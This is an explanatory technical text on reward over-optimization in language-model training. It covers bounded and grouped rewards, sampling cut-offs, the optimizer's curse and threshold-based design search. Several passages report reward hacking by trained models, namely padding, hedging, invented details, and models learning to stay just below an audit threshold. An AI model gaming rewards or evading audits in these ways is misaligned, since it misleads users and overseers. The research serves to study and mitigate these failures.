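Capping the reward removes the incentive to raise the score past the cap. If the training reward is the score or 5, whichever is lower, answers scoring 6 and 16 get the same reward. A gentler alternative is the sigmoid function, $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$, which approaches 1 without reaching it. Raising x from 0 to 2 adds 0.38 to the reward, while raising it from 4 to 6 adds less than 0.02. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) uses a curve that steeply penalizes scores below a set threshold and flattens above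 it.

Combined with the usual KL penalty, a bounded reward also restores a cap on every single answer, which a KL penalty alone doesn't provide. The policy with the best balance of reward r and penalty gives answer y the probability

$$\pi(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'}\pi_0(y')\,e^{r(y')/\beta}}.$$

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the denominator is at least 1, so no answer can become more than $e^{1/\beta}$ times as likely as before. This cap is about 7 when β = 0.5 but about 22,000 when β = 0.1, so it is useful only when the penalty is fairly strong.

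A pass-or-fail reward does better because the best policy multiplies the probability of every passing answer by the same factor, which is at most 1/q when a fraction q of the original answers pass. As the penalty weight β approaches zero, this policy converges to a quantilizer. With no penalty, however, any mixture of passing answers earns full reward, even one made up entirely of exploits. Real training only approximates the best policy, so these caps don't strictly apply to the models it produces.

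### Score ceilings in a small dialogue model

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of ceilings in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, to continue everyday conversations. One proxy measured how closely the model's reply matched the wording of a human reply, and another measured whether the two replies had the same intent, such as asking a question. They used an average of other measures of text quality and variety as the true objective because human ratings were too expensive.

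As training raised either proxy, the true score rose and then fell. The researchers called the turning value a proxy point, and they set the targets for both proxies at these points. They then compared several ways of using the targets:

- **Satisficing alone** penalized the model for missing either target, with fixed weights on the two proxies.
- **Maximizing under a ceiling** raised both proxies as far as possible without exceeding the targets.
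- **Reaching the targets with minimal drift** kept the model as close as possible to its original behaviour while the proxies hit their targets. One version required the exact values, and another allowed higher ones.

The two minimal-drift versions had the best true scores, with the exact version slightly ahead at the end, so aiming for the targets was not enough by itself. Moskovitz and colleagues suspect that the successful versions benefited from adjusting the proxy weights throughout training, which the satisficing-only version did not do. Unstable training probably hurt the results of maximizing under a ceiling.

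The thresholds had to be fairly accurate. Setting them 10 percent too low sped up early progress but lowered the final score, and setting them 10 percent too high pushed the proxies past the point where they were useful. Because the two proxies were correlated, the right threshold for one also depended on the other, and thresholds found by considering both together worked better than thresholds found separately.

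Finding these values required true scores from several training runs. A later search procedure found good thresholds within a single run, but it still needed the true score during that run. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reused the approach with one language-model scorer. It set the ceiling by comparing that scorer with a gold model over several runs and taking the most conservative value.

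### A bounded reward that survives long training

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, propose two design principles: the reward should have a bound, and it should rise quickly at first and then level off gradually. Their method, Preference As Reward (PAR), computes

$$r_{\mathrm{RL}}=\sigma(r-r_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where r is the score of the model's answer and $r_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the score of a reference answer to the same prompt. This is the probability, according to the reward model, that a person would prefer the new answer. Training starts where the sigmoid is steepest, because the model's first answers score about the same as the reference answers.

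They trained Gemma2-2B, a model with about two billion parameters, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard RLHF algorithm. With ordinary rewards, the proxy score kept rising while the model's answers got much worse. Lowering a fixed ceiling on the reward reduced the problem, which supports the first principle. The table shows how often another AI model, DeepSeek-V3, rated the trained model's answers above the starting model's, after a correction for length. The "best checkpoint" is the saved version with the highest win rate on a separate test set during the same pass through the data.

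| Reward | Win rate after one full pass | Win rate of best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary score | 0.1% | 70.5% |
| Score clipped around its running average | 0.0% | 70.6% |
| Score rescaled by its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| Combined weights of five reward models | 60.7% | 70.0% |
| PAR | 70.8% | 69.4% |

The clipped reward failed even though it always had an upper limit. The limit was one standard deviation above the running average, so it rose whenever the model's scores did. Simon's chooser may lower an aspiration level after a disappointing search, but a limit that rises with every success gives no lasting protection.

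PAR did not produce a better model than ordinary training did before the ordinary run collapsed. Fu and colleagues describe the benefit as a wider window in which to stop training. This is valuable when the owner can't check true quality often, since the ordinary run ended with a useless model. PAR also held up when the researchers doubled the training time, while the rescaled reward and the combined reward models did not. Fu and colleagues still consider hacking unavoidable if training continues long enough.

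### Equal rewards for answers of nearly equal quality

A reward can also ignore small differences at every level, without setting a ceiling. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows why this might help, using a prompt that asks for the name of a winner at Wimbledon 2019. The reward model Skywork V1 gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic, the men's singles champion, and −19.3 to Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles. Jack Sock, who won nothing there that year, got −18.8. A model trained on these scores would learn to prefer some correct answers to others for no good reason.

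The method estimates how uncertain each score is by running the reward model four times, each time with a random 2 percent of its internal units switched off. It then groups answers whose scores probably differ by less than a set amount and gives every answer in a group the same whole-number reward, with larger rewards for higher-scoring groups.

Ties matter particularly in group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the training algorithm used in the study. GRPO compares several answers to the same prompt and rewards each one according to how far it is above or below the group's average, relative to the spread of scores. If eight answers are equally good but one scores slightly higher because it hedges, this rescaling can turn the tiny advantage into a strong push towards hedging, which disappears if all eight receive the same reward.

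In a controlled test, researchers trained reward models mostly on whether an answer followed instructions, but included some examples that favoured hedging words such as "possibly". With 20 percent hedging examples, a model trained on the raw scores hedged more and became less accurate, eventually answering a riddle with "a Casino possibly". Training on grouped scores limited the hedging and preserved accuracy. Clipping the most extreme scores worked well with 10 percent hedging examples but failed badly with 20 percent.

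They also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with four existing reward models and tested it on mathematics and instruction following, where a program can check the answers. Grouping was better by more than one standard deviation in 10 of 24 comparisons and roughly equal in the other 14. The table gives accuracy on MATH, a set of difficult maths problems on which the model scored 47.2 percent before this training. Each cell shows the result with raw scores, then with grouped scores, averaged over three runs.

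| Reward model | Weak KL penalty | Strong KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 48.0 → 49.6 | 51.9 → 52.6 |
| Skywork V2 | 50.1 → 47.8 | 51.6 → 33.4 |
| GRM | 39.5 → 45.9 | 48.5 → 49.0 |
| ArmoRM | 19.1 → 38.0 | 20.8 → 45.1 |

Grouping helped most where training on raw scores had made the model much worse. It recovered much of the loss, but the model still did worse on MATH than it had before training with those reward models. The study counts the drop from 51.6 to 33.4 as a draw because one run collapsed, which made the average very uncertain. That is statistically reasonable with three runs per setting, but it doesn't show that grouping is harmless.

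### Satisficing or less noise?

PAR's success may owe more to stable training than to satisficing. PPO uses a second network, the critic, to predict future rewards, and very large rewards make those predictions unreliable. Fu and colleagues prove that bounded rewards limit the variance in what the critic has to predict. When they switched to GRPO, which has no critic, they saw no reward hacking even with ordinary scores, and PAR was only slightly better late in training.

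The sigmoid also strengthens the KL penalty relative to the reward. Its slope is never more than one quarter, so an extra point of proxy score adds at most 0.25 to the reward, while the penalty for drifting stays the same. Fu and colleagues found that increasing the penalty tenfold also reduced hacking. Rescaling scores by their minimum and maximum has a similar effect without making the reward level off, and it came close to PAR after one pass through the data. But it failed during the second pass, which suggests that levelling off helps in longer training. A direct test of levelling off would compare PAR with an unbounded reward whose slope matches PAR's at the start.

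An unstable critic is a less likely explanation for the hedging experiment, because Viswanathan and colleagues used GRPO throughout, which has no critic, and the model still learned to hedge when trained on raw scores. Random noise in the scorer doesn't fully explain the result either. On a benchmark of equally good answers, averaging four noisy scores from the same reward model did not help it recognize ties. Averaging removes random variation but not a consistent preference for hedging. Grouping scores can remove that preference as long as the bonus for hedging is smaller than the difference between a good answer and a bad one.

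This approach applies satisficing to the differences between scores rather than to the scores themselves. On the same benchmark, a cruder version that replaced scores with a pass or fail at the median had the worst overall balance between recognizing ties and separating good answers from bad for all four reward models, because it treated too many good and bad answers alike.

### Who sets the threshold, and what if exploits pass it?

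A threshold limits selection only if enough options can meet it without exploiting the scorer. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) notes that when only the best option passes, satisficing is the same as optimizing. Someone must therefore choose the threshold. Moskovitz and colleagues needed true scores to set theirs. Viswanathan and colleagues used 13 handwritten prompts, with answers labelled by hand as equally good or not, and had to choose different settings for different reward models. PAR is much easier to use because it needs only one reference answer per prompt, but its reward levels off at a point set by the reference answer's score, regardless of where the scorer's errors begin.

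A threshold can't distinguish an exploit from an honest answer when both pass. Suppose the pass mark in the chatbot example admits the ten highest-scoring drafts. Training with a pass-or-fail reward and a very small KL penalty can at best match a random draw from those ten, which still returns the padded draft 10 percent of the time. In practice, training may favour whichever passing answers are easiest to learn, and a model can learn to pad more easily than it can learn new facts. The ceiling on the reward would discourage a thirty-page answer but not the three-page one.

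Some exploits probably still pass when the target is an ordinary score. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) found that between 41 and 66 percent of the proxy gain from training did not reflect better true quality. One of their reward models gave higher scores to confident, specific answers without checking facts. Models trained on it invented details about nonexistent people or things in at least 97 percent of the tests. An invented detail can look as specific as a real one, so a lower target score would not necessarily make invention less useful.

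Trained models may also adapt to the threshold. Wang and colleagues report an early sign of this in an experiment where audits targeted answers above a threshold and the models learned to stay just below it.

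## What does cutting off unlikely words and sampling the rest do for language models?

Cutting off unlikely words keeps a language model's text coherent, and sampling from the rest prevents repetitive loops. Researchers demonstrated both effects on models from 2019. The rule does little to prevent the gaming of a reward model, because the only score it uses is the language model's own probability for each word.

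A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a separate rule, called the sampler, picks one. Many samplers first discard the tokens below some cut-off, then draw one of the rest at random. This is threshold-then-randomize with a weighted draw, so if one remaining token was twice as likely as another before the cut, it still is afterward.

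### Three cut-offs on one example

Suppose the text so far is "The soup was too" and the model considers only seven candidates for the next word. Three common rules would cut this list in different places.

- **Top-k** keeps the k most likely tokens.
- **Top-p**, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, introduced it.
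- **Min-p** keeps every token that is at least some fixed fraction as likely as the top one. Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Turning Up the Heat*, proposed it and suggest a fraction between 0.05 and 0.1.

| Next word | Model's probability | Top-k, k = 3 | Top-p, p = 0.9 | Min-p, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot | 40% | 47.6% | 43.5% | 41.2% |
| salty | 30% | 35.7% | 32.6% | 30.9% |
| cold | 14% | 16.7% | 15.2% | 14.4% |
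| thin | 8% | – | 8.7% | 8.2% |
| sweet | 5% | – | – | 5.2% |
| loud | 2% | – | – | – |
| Tuesday | 1% | – | – | – |

Top-p keeps four words here because the first three add up to only 84 percent. Min-p sets its cut-off at 4 percent, a tenth of the 40 percent for "hot", so it keeps "sweet". Each rule then divides the probabilities of the words it keeps by their total.

The choice of rule matters more when the model gives one word nearly all the probability. If "Paris" has a probability of 96 percent and no other word has more than 2 percent, top-p and min-p at these settings keep only "Paris", while top-k with k = 3 also keeps two wrong words. When dozens of words would fit, a small k excludes most of them, which makes the text bland.

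Top-p is almost exactly a quantilizer whose base pool is the model's own distribution, ranked by those same probabilities. It differs in keeping all of the token that straddles the cut-off, where a quantilizer keeps only part. No token can become more than 1/p times as likely as before, which is about 1.11 times for p = 0.9. Top-k and min-p have no such fixed cap, since the share of probability that survives changes from step to step. Even top-p's caps multiply across tokens, so they barely limit how much more likely a long text can become. At p = 0.9, a particular 200-token text can become up to 1.4 billion times as likely.

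Developers usually combine a cut-off with a temperature t, which raises each probability to the power 1/t and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature below 1 favours the most likely tokens, and a temperature of 0 means always choosing the most likely one, which is called greedy decoding. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more equal.

Flattening the distribution with a high temperature can make top-p keep thousands of irrelevant tokens. If the soup example had 30,000 more irrelevant tokens, each with a probability of one in ten million, their combined probability would be 0.3 percent. At a temperature of 2 their share would rise to 80 percent, and top-p with p = 0.9 would keep about 26,000 of them to reach its total. Nearly four in five draws would then return one of them. Min-p would exclude them all, because each is still far less likely than "hot", but it would readmit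 "loud" and "Tuesday".

### Why the most probable text is often a bad one

If a model's probabilities measured quality, the best rule would be to return the most probable text. Translation systems approximated this with beam search, which extends a few partial translations in parallel and drops the others. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) used an exact search to find the most probable translation. Adding a token cannot raise a translation's probability, so the search could abandon any partial translation less probable than the best complete one found so far.

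One study used exact search, which always finds a model's most probable output, on 2,169 English news sentences and a standard model that translated them into German. For 51.8 percent of the sentences, the most probable translation was empty. BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation, was 2.1 for exact search and 30.3 for beam search, which kept ten partial translations at a time. Beam search was usable because it missed the most probable output for 57.7 percent of the sentences. A stronger model still gave its highest probability to an empty translation for 25.8 percent of the sentences.

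Choosing the most probable output favours short ones, because an output's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If each token of a good 20-token translation has a probability of 70 percent, the whole translation has a probability of about 0.08 percent. An empty translation with a probability of 0.1 percent would rank higher, although random sampling would return it only once in a thousand tries on average.

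Exact search fails mostly because it is biased towards short outputs. On the 48 percent of sentences where Stahlberg and Byrne could run the comparison, exact search restricted to the length of the human translation scored 37.9, slightly better than the 37.0 for beam search. So maximizing did no harm once they had removed this bias, though a real system can't know the right length in advance. The usual remedy, dividing the log-probability by the length, brought exact search to 36.4.

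Holtzman and colleagues studied a different failure in open-ended writing by having GPT-2 Large continue the openings of web pages. They generated 5,000 continuations with each method, each up to 200 tokens long. They counted a text as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row. They also measured perplexity, which is higher when the text is harder for the model to predict. A perplexity of 12 means that the tokens are about as hard to predict as a choice among 12 equally likely options.

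| Method | Repetitive texts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Human text | 0.28% | 12.4 |
| Greedy decoding | 73.66% | 1.5 |
| Beam search, width 16 | 28.94% | 1.5 |
| Sampling without a cut-off | 0.22% | 22.7 |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 0.78% | 6.9 |
| Top-k, k = 640 | 0.28% | 13.8 |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 0.36% | 13.1 |

Text sampled without any cut-off repeated itself as rarely as human text, so the randomness prevented loops. The model gave a phrase a higher probability each time it was repeated, so a rule that always picks the most likely token keeps repeating the phrase once a loop starts.

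The cut-off solves a different problem, which is that the tiny probabilities a model gives to tens of thousands of unlikely tokens add up to too much. Each such token drawn also becomes part of the context for the tokens that follow. If each draw has a 1 percent chance of picking an absurd token, 87 percent of 200-token texts will contain at least one. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) prove in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* that discarding tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every sampled token has a nonzero true probability. The guarantee is modest, since a possible word can still be a poor or false one.

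Human judges' ratings agreed with this. On a scale that combines the model's probabilities with the judges' ratings of how typical a text seemed, top-p scored 0.97, top-k with k = 640 scored 0.94, and sampling without a cut-off scored 0.67. Rules that exclude tokens score close to zero on this scale, so Holtzman and colleagues tested versions of top-p and top-k with a tenth of the uncut distribution mixed back in.

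### Is min-p better than top-p?

Nguyen and colleagues claimed that min-p improves both quality and diversity, especially at high temperatures. The 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference, chose their paper for an oral presentation. The table gives some of their accuracy figures for the model Mistral 7B on GSM8K and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions.

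| Test and rule | t = 0.7 | t = 1 | t = 1.5 | t = 2 | t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, top-p | 36.1% | 27.7% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GSM8K, min-p | 35.2% | 30.9% | 18.4% | 6.2% | 0.0% |
| GPQA, top-p | 29.0% | 25.0% | 24.8% | 6.5% | 0.5% |
| GPQA, min-p | 29.2% | 25.9% | 28.1% | 26.3% | 24.6% |

Min-p and top-p differ greatly only at temperatures of 1.5 and above, which someone who wants correct answers has no reason to use. On GSM8K, both rules did best at 0.7, and top-p was slightly ahead. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25 percent. Min-p kept the model coherent enough to name an option at a temperature of 3, but these scores are little evidence that it reasoned well.

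Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, re-examined the evidence and rejected the claim. They began with a study in which people rated text for quality and diversity. The original paper had left out a third of the ratings, all for sampling without a cut-off, and had based its claim of a consistent advantage on a single test that pooled every setting, including one where top-p had a poorly chosen p of 0.1.

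Schaeffer and colleagues instead ran 12 separate comparisons in the setting meant to produce diverse text. Min-p was significantly better in five at the usual 5 percent level, but in only one after a correction for the 12 tests. Min-p had the higher average in all 12, which is compatible with a small advantage, so the results don't establish that the rules are equal. However, the comparisons share raters and texts, so they aren't independent. Nguyen's team then ran a second study with longer reading times and complete stories. Min-p led there only under conditions where its own ratings were lower than at other available settings.

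Schaeffer and colleagues also tested the rules more thoroughly on GSM8K, using nine models in both base and instruction-tuned versions, 31 temperatures and six cut-off values for each truncating rule. To make the comparison fair, they tried the same number of settings for each rule and compared the best results. Min-p was mostly indistinguishable from the others, though it scored higher for two models with a different prompt format. In the original paper's tests with an AI judge, min-p had received about twice as much tuning as top-p. That paper had also reported the better of two win rates for min-p and the worse of two for top-p.

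Nguyen's team also withdrew a claim that more than 54,000 repositories on the code-hosting site GitHub used min-p. The number came from a search for the term, which returns many false matches.

The GSM8K test measures only accuracy, so it can't show whether min-p gives more varied text at the same quality. Schaeffer and colleagues limit their conclusions to the original evidence and their extensions of it. Min-p's remaining advantage is that it does less damage when someone sets the temperature too high, much as soft best-of-N did when N was too large.

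### Current models and their settings

The percentages for empty translations and loops come from models trained only to translate or to predict web text. Developers now train chat models further on human preferences, and reasoning models on reaching correct answers. After this training, a word's probability no longer estimates how often people would write it. Lowering the temperature, which favors likely words more strongly, can also help on problems with one right answer. Without a cut-off, Mistral 7B solved 29.6 percent of the GSM8K problems at a temperature of 0.7 and 17.5 percent at a temperature of 1.

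Loops can still occur, however. Google's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* strongly recommends a temperature of 1 for these reasoning models and warns that lower values may cause looping or worse performance, but it doesn't say how often.

The main commercial providers are now withdrawing these settings:

- **OpenAI.** OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature and top-p from their requests unless they have turned reasoning off. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't allow that, while GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do.
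- **Google.** Google (2026) deprecated temperature, top-p and top-k on July 21, 2026. From Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite onwards, its interface ignores them, and Google plans to reject requests that include them in future model generations. For more predictable output, it advises developers to write explicit rules into the instructions.
- **Anthropic.** In 2025, Anthropic let users of Claude Sonnet 4.5 set temperature or top-p but not both. On Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, any value other than the default returns an error. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) warn that all three settings can also cause errors on Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October, while the older Sonnet 4.6 still accepts them.

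The companies may still draw tokens at random, but they choose the rule, and their customers can no longer adjust it. People who run open models on their own computers can still adjust theirs, and common software for running these models, such as Hugging Face Transformers and vLLM, includes min-p.

### Likely words can still make a bad answer

Cutting off unlikely tokens guards against one kind of passive error, the language model's overestimates of how probable rare tokens are. A reward model's errors are about whole answers, and the sampler doesn't use the reward model. Every word in the padded chatbot answer may be likely. If training against the reward model has made padding probable, the cut-off keeps it. Better ratings for top-p text are therefore not evidence that the rule resists a gamed reward.

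Cutting off the least likely tokens could also help indirectly when a reward model later picks among complete answers, because the pool would contain fewer strange texts for it to overrate. The sampling experiments did not test this. Researchers could test it by running best-of-N on answers sampled with and without a cut-off, then comparing the true scores of the selected answers.

Random outputs also give a user who can retry many draws at a rare bad answer.

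## What happens when engineers pick designs with an imperfect predictive model?

The design with the highest predicted performance tends to fall short of its prediction, even if the model's predictions are right on average. Choosing at random among the leading designs reduces the shortfall but usually gives a worse design. In simulated tests, staying close to known designs avoided the most extreme prediction errors, while retraining the model did more to improve the designs. These tests included no deliberately planted errors, so their results apply only to passive error.

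### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, consider three options that are all worth zero. Each estimate is the true value plus an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, so no estimate is biased. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so someone who picks that option will be disappointed by 0.85 on average. With ten options the expected overestimate is about 1.54, and with a million it is about 4.9.

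The disappointment is smaller when the options' true values differ, because the best option is then often chosen for its true value rather than for an error in its estimate. According to a correction that Smith and Winkler published in 2007, if the three true values lie one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 and the chooser finds the best option 73 percent of the time. At three standard deviations apart, the figures are 0.07 and 98 percent. The original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a simulation error.

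A random draw from the top three of ten equal options has an expected overestimate of 1.07, since the second- and third-highest estimates average 1.00 and 0.66. The owner gets a lower forecast but not a better option, because all ten have the same true value. When the options differ, the draw also lowers the expected true value of the chosen option. The table compares ten equal options with ten whose true values are normally distributed around zero, with the same spread as the errors.

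| Rule | Equal options: estimate | Equal options: true value | Varied options: estimate | Varied options: true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest estimate | 1.54 | 0 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| Random draw from the top three | 1.07 | 0 | 1.51 | 0.75 |
| Highest estimate after shrinking | 0 | 0 | 1.09 | 1.09 |

With varied options, the random draw lowers both the overestimate and the true value by 31 percent. Shrinking the estimates with the earlier formula for regressional failure removes the disappointment without lowering the true value. The formula halves the estimates of the varied options and reduces those of the equal ones to zero. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post about Smith and Winkler's paper, points out that they use a method of this kind, hierarchical Bayesian analysis.

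Shrinking can also change the choice when some estimates are noisier than others, because it uses the error variances and a random draw does not. Suppose one option has an estimate of 3 with an error variance of 3, and another has an estimate of 2 with an error variance of 1. If true values average zero and have a variance of 1, the estimates shrink to 0.75 and 1, so the second option is the better choice.

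### Designs beyond the data

A surrogate model is trained on past measurements to predict how a new protein, molecule or material would perform. It can score millions of candidates in the time a laboratory takes to test one. Its prediction is the proxy, and the design's real performance is the true objective.

The model's errors are often worse than random noise. *Autofocused oracles for model-based design* (Fannjiang and Listgarten, 2020) explains that engineers have to leave the region of the training data to find something better than what they already have, and that predictions become unreliable outside it. The model's estimates of its own uncertainty become unreliable there too. This is extremal failure, and it weakens the case for shrinking the predictions, which depends on knowing how large the errors are.

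Ma and Zhao (2026) prove in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* that even a surrogate that explains nearly all the variation in true values can pick the worst candidate. For example, a model might predict 9,999 of 10,000 designs exactly but rank the worst one first. If the true values are evenly spread, its R² (the share of variation it explains) is still about 0.999. *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2026) proves that training a surrogate to rank designs correctly gives stronger guarantees than training it to predict their values.

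### Sampling designs that pass a threshold

Brookes, Park and Listgarten (2019), in *Conditioning by adaptive sampling for robust design*, propose a method, CbAS, that doesn't search directly for the highest prediction. It starts from a prior, a generative model trained on known sequences, and asks what a sequence from that prior would look like if its property passed a threshold. Writing S for passing, the target distribution is

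$$p(x\mid S)=\frac{P(S\mid x)\,p(x)}{P(S)}.$$

Here $p(x)$ is the prior probability of sequence x, and $P(S\mid x)$ is the surrogate's estimate of the chance that x passes. If these estimates were all 0 or 1, CbAS would be a quantilizer that uses the prior as its base pool. Even when they aren't, no sequence can become more than $1/P(S)$ times as likely as it was under the prior.

That cap is weak in practice, because CbAS sets its final threshold at the highest value the surrogate predicts for any sequence, and almost nothing from the prior reaches it. Most of the protection comes from the prior. Suppose the surrogate gives each prediction a normal error. A sequence predicted to land exactly on the threshold then has a 50 percent chance of passing, and one predicted to land a standard deviation below it has a 16 percent chance. The higher prediction makes a sequence only about three times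 as likely to pass, so a bizarre sequence that the prior makes a thousand times rarer will seldom appear. An overconfident surrogate removes this protection. If its standard deviation were a tenth as large, the lower sequence would be ten standard deviations below the threshold and would have practically no chance of passing.

Few samples from the prior would pass such a high threshold, so CbAS raises it in stages:

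1. Draw sequences from the current search model, which starts as a copy of the prior.
2. Set the threshold at a chosen percentile of their predicted values.
3. Weight each sequence by its chance of passing, multiplied by its probability under the prior and divided by its probability under the current search model.
4. Retrain the search model on the weighted sequences and repeat.

Brookes and colleagues tested CbAS on green fluorescent protein, which biologists use as a marker. To score sequences that nobody had made, they fitted one model to about 34,000 measured proteins and treated its predictions as the true brightness. They then trained surrogates on 5,000 sequences from the dimmest fifth. They gave CbAS and seven other methods the same budget, which was 10,000 sequences for the methods that work by sampling.

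CbAS reached the highest true fluorescence, and the sequences it predicted to be brighter generally were brighter. Three methods that used no prior found sequences with high predicted but low true fluorescence. Brookes and colleagues present these results in charts, without exact figures.

Fannjiang and Listgarten do give figures, for a search for materials that superconduct at high temperatures. Their ground truth was also a model, trained on 21,263 known materials, and they trained their surrogates on simulated data based on the lower 80 percent. For each method, they took the 20 percent of designs with the highest predictions and checked their ground-truth values. The table also shows results from retraining the surrogate during the search, with more weight on existing data that resembled the designs under consideration. Figures are in kelvin, averaged over ten trials.

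| Method | Typical prediction error | Median true temperature | Median after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| CbAS | 17.2 | 51.5 | 76.4 |
| DbAS (like CbAS, without the prior) | 29.6 | 57.0 | 78.9 |
| Feedback (retrains on designs above a fixed threshold) | 17.5 | 49.2 | 64.2 |
| Reward-weighted regression (exponential weights) | 7.4 | 43.4 | 71.4 |
| Cross-entropy method (keeps a top fraction) | 148.3 | 34.5 | 67.0 |
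| CMA-ES (an evolutionary search) | 27,493 | 42.1 | 50.2 |

CMA-ES found designs whose predicted temperatures were typically wrong by tens of thousands of degrees. CbAS made no errors on that scale, and its errors were also smaller than those of DbAS. Its median design was 5.5 degrees worse than that of DbAS, though its best design was better (103.8 against 98.4). When Brookes and Listgarten (2018) introduced DbAS in *Design by adaptive sampling*, they warned that a prior might restrict the search unnecessarily, and the worse median gives that worry some support.

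Prediction error is therefore a poor guide to design quality. Reward-weighted regression had the smallest error but a lower median than CbAS, DbAS or the feedback method. Retraining raised its error to 12.7 but also raised its median by 28 degrees. For CbAS, retraining raised the median by about 25 degrees and increased the share of leading designs that beat everything in the training data from 0.11 to 3.78 percent. Correcting the proxy made more difference here than adding a prior to the selection rule, and it required no new measurements.

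### How keeping the top fraction turns into maximizing

The cross-entropy method draws a batch of designs, keeps an elite fraction, fits a new distribution to the elite and draws the next batch from it. Each round resembles a quantilizer, but every round after the first selects from a pool that earlier rounds have already filtered. With an exact fit, T rounds that each keep a fraction q are equivalent to one draw from the top $q^T$ of the original pool. For example, ten rounds that each keep the top 20 percent amount to one draw from the top ten-millionth. Caps multiply in the same way when a quantilizer makes many separate choices, which weakens it.

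In the earlier pool of 10,000 options with ten exploits at the top, three rounds of keeping the top 10 percent leave only the exploits. A real search fits a smooth distribution to the options it keeps, so it can also produce designs that were never in the pool and that the original cap does not cover.

Replacing the cut-off with a chance of passing doesn't solve the problem. Suppose one design has a 90 percent chance of passing a fixed threshold and another has a 60 percent chance. One round of weighting by these chances raises the first design's probability relative to the second's by a factor of 1.5. DbAS applies such weights in every round, so after ten rounds the factor is about 58, and with enough rounds the design with the best chance gets nearly all the probability. CbAS also divides by each design's probability under the current search model, which cancels the selection from earlier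 rounds and keeps the factor at 1.5.

This correction doesn't stop the threshold from rising or apply to the last step. In the fluorescence test, the final choice would be the sequence with the highest prediction seen so far, so CbAS restricts the pool and then maximizes within it. An engineer who wants a quantilizer's protection has to fix the total amount of selection in advance and draw the final design at random from the remaining candidates.

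### What recent benchmarks found

Researchers still use CbAS as a baseline. *Uncertainty Aware Quality-Diversity Optimization For Offline Biological Sequence Design* (2026) compares it with other methods on three sequence design tasks. The paper again takes its true values from a model trained on a larger, hidden dataset, so a poor design would count as a success if both that model and the one used to pick designs overrated it.

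Ma and Zhao avoided this problem with tasks small enough to measure every option. They trained one type of machine learning model with each of 1,152 combinations of settings and another type with each of 576, and used an existing benchmark that contains the measured accuracy of 15,625 neural network designs. They then used surrogates to pick the best option from random pools of up to 1,000. A pick failed if the surrogate's prediction exceeded the measured value by more than 5 percent of the range in the first two tasks, or by more than two points of accuracy in the third.

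A surrogate's overall rate of overrating options did not predict how often its picks failed. Some random forests and nearest-neighbour models overrated up to a third of all options, yet their failure rates fell to zero as the pools grew. This is probably because these models average past measurements, so they cannot predict a value above the best one in their training data. Linear models were erratic. Two of them, built the same way, each overrated about a quarter of the options in the 576-option task, but with pools of 1,000, one model's picks never failed and the other's always did.

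Ma and Zhao also used a surrogate trained only on below-median options to make selections without any checks. The predicted score was 0.43, but the true score was 0.34, a gap equal to 22 percent of the range of true scores.

These benchmarks are computational, but laboratory checks can also fail. Ma and Zhao describe an automated laboratory, guided by predictions for millions of crystals, that reportedly made dozens of new compounds within weeks. Researchers who re-examined the evidence concluded that most of the compounds were misidentified or already known.

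### Robust satisficing

Robust satisficing uses a "good enough" target in a different way. It accepts a lower predicted result in return for less sensitivity to errors in the model, and no random draw is involved. Long, Sim and Zhou (2023), in *Robust Satisficing*, formulate it for business decisions such as investment and inventory. The manager sets a target τ for the expected reward, below the best that the model predicts, and the method solves

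$$\min_{x,\;\kappa\ge 0}\ \kappa\quad\text{subject to}\quad \tau-\mathbb{E}_{P}[f(x,z)]\le \kappa\,\Delta(P,\hat P)\ \text{ for every distribution } P.$$

Here x is the decision, z represents uncertain quantities such as prices, and f is the reward. $\hat P$ is the distribution estimated from data, and Δ measures how far another distribution P is from it. κ is the decision's fragility, which limits how fast the reward can fall below the target as reality departs from the estimate. If reality matches the estimate, Δ is zero and the decision must meet the target.

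Suppose plan A has a predicted profit of 100 and loses 10 for every unit by which reality differs from the model, while plan B has a predicted profit of 92 and loses 4 per unit. A maximizer picks A. With a target of 90, both plans qualify, and robust satisficing picks B because its fragility is lower (4, compared with 10 for A). With a target of 95, only A qualifies. B earns more than A if the model is off by more than about 1.3 units.

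Long and colleagues tested the method on an investment portfolio and on stock levels in a supply network. On new data, its decisions did better on several measures than decisions optimized against past data. *Robust Conic Satisficing* (Ramachandra and Sim, 2021) reports a significant improvement over the classic Markowitz method of choosing investments.

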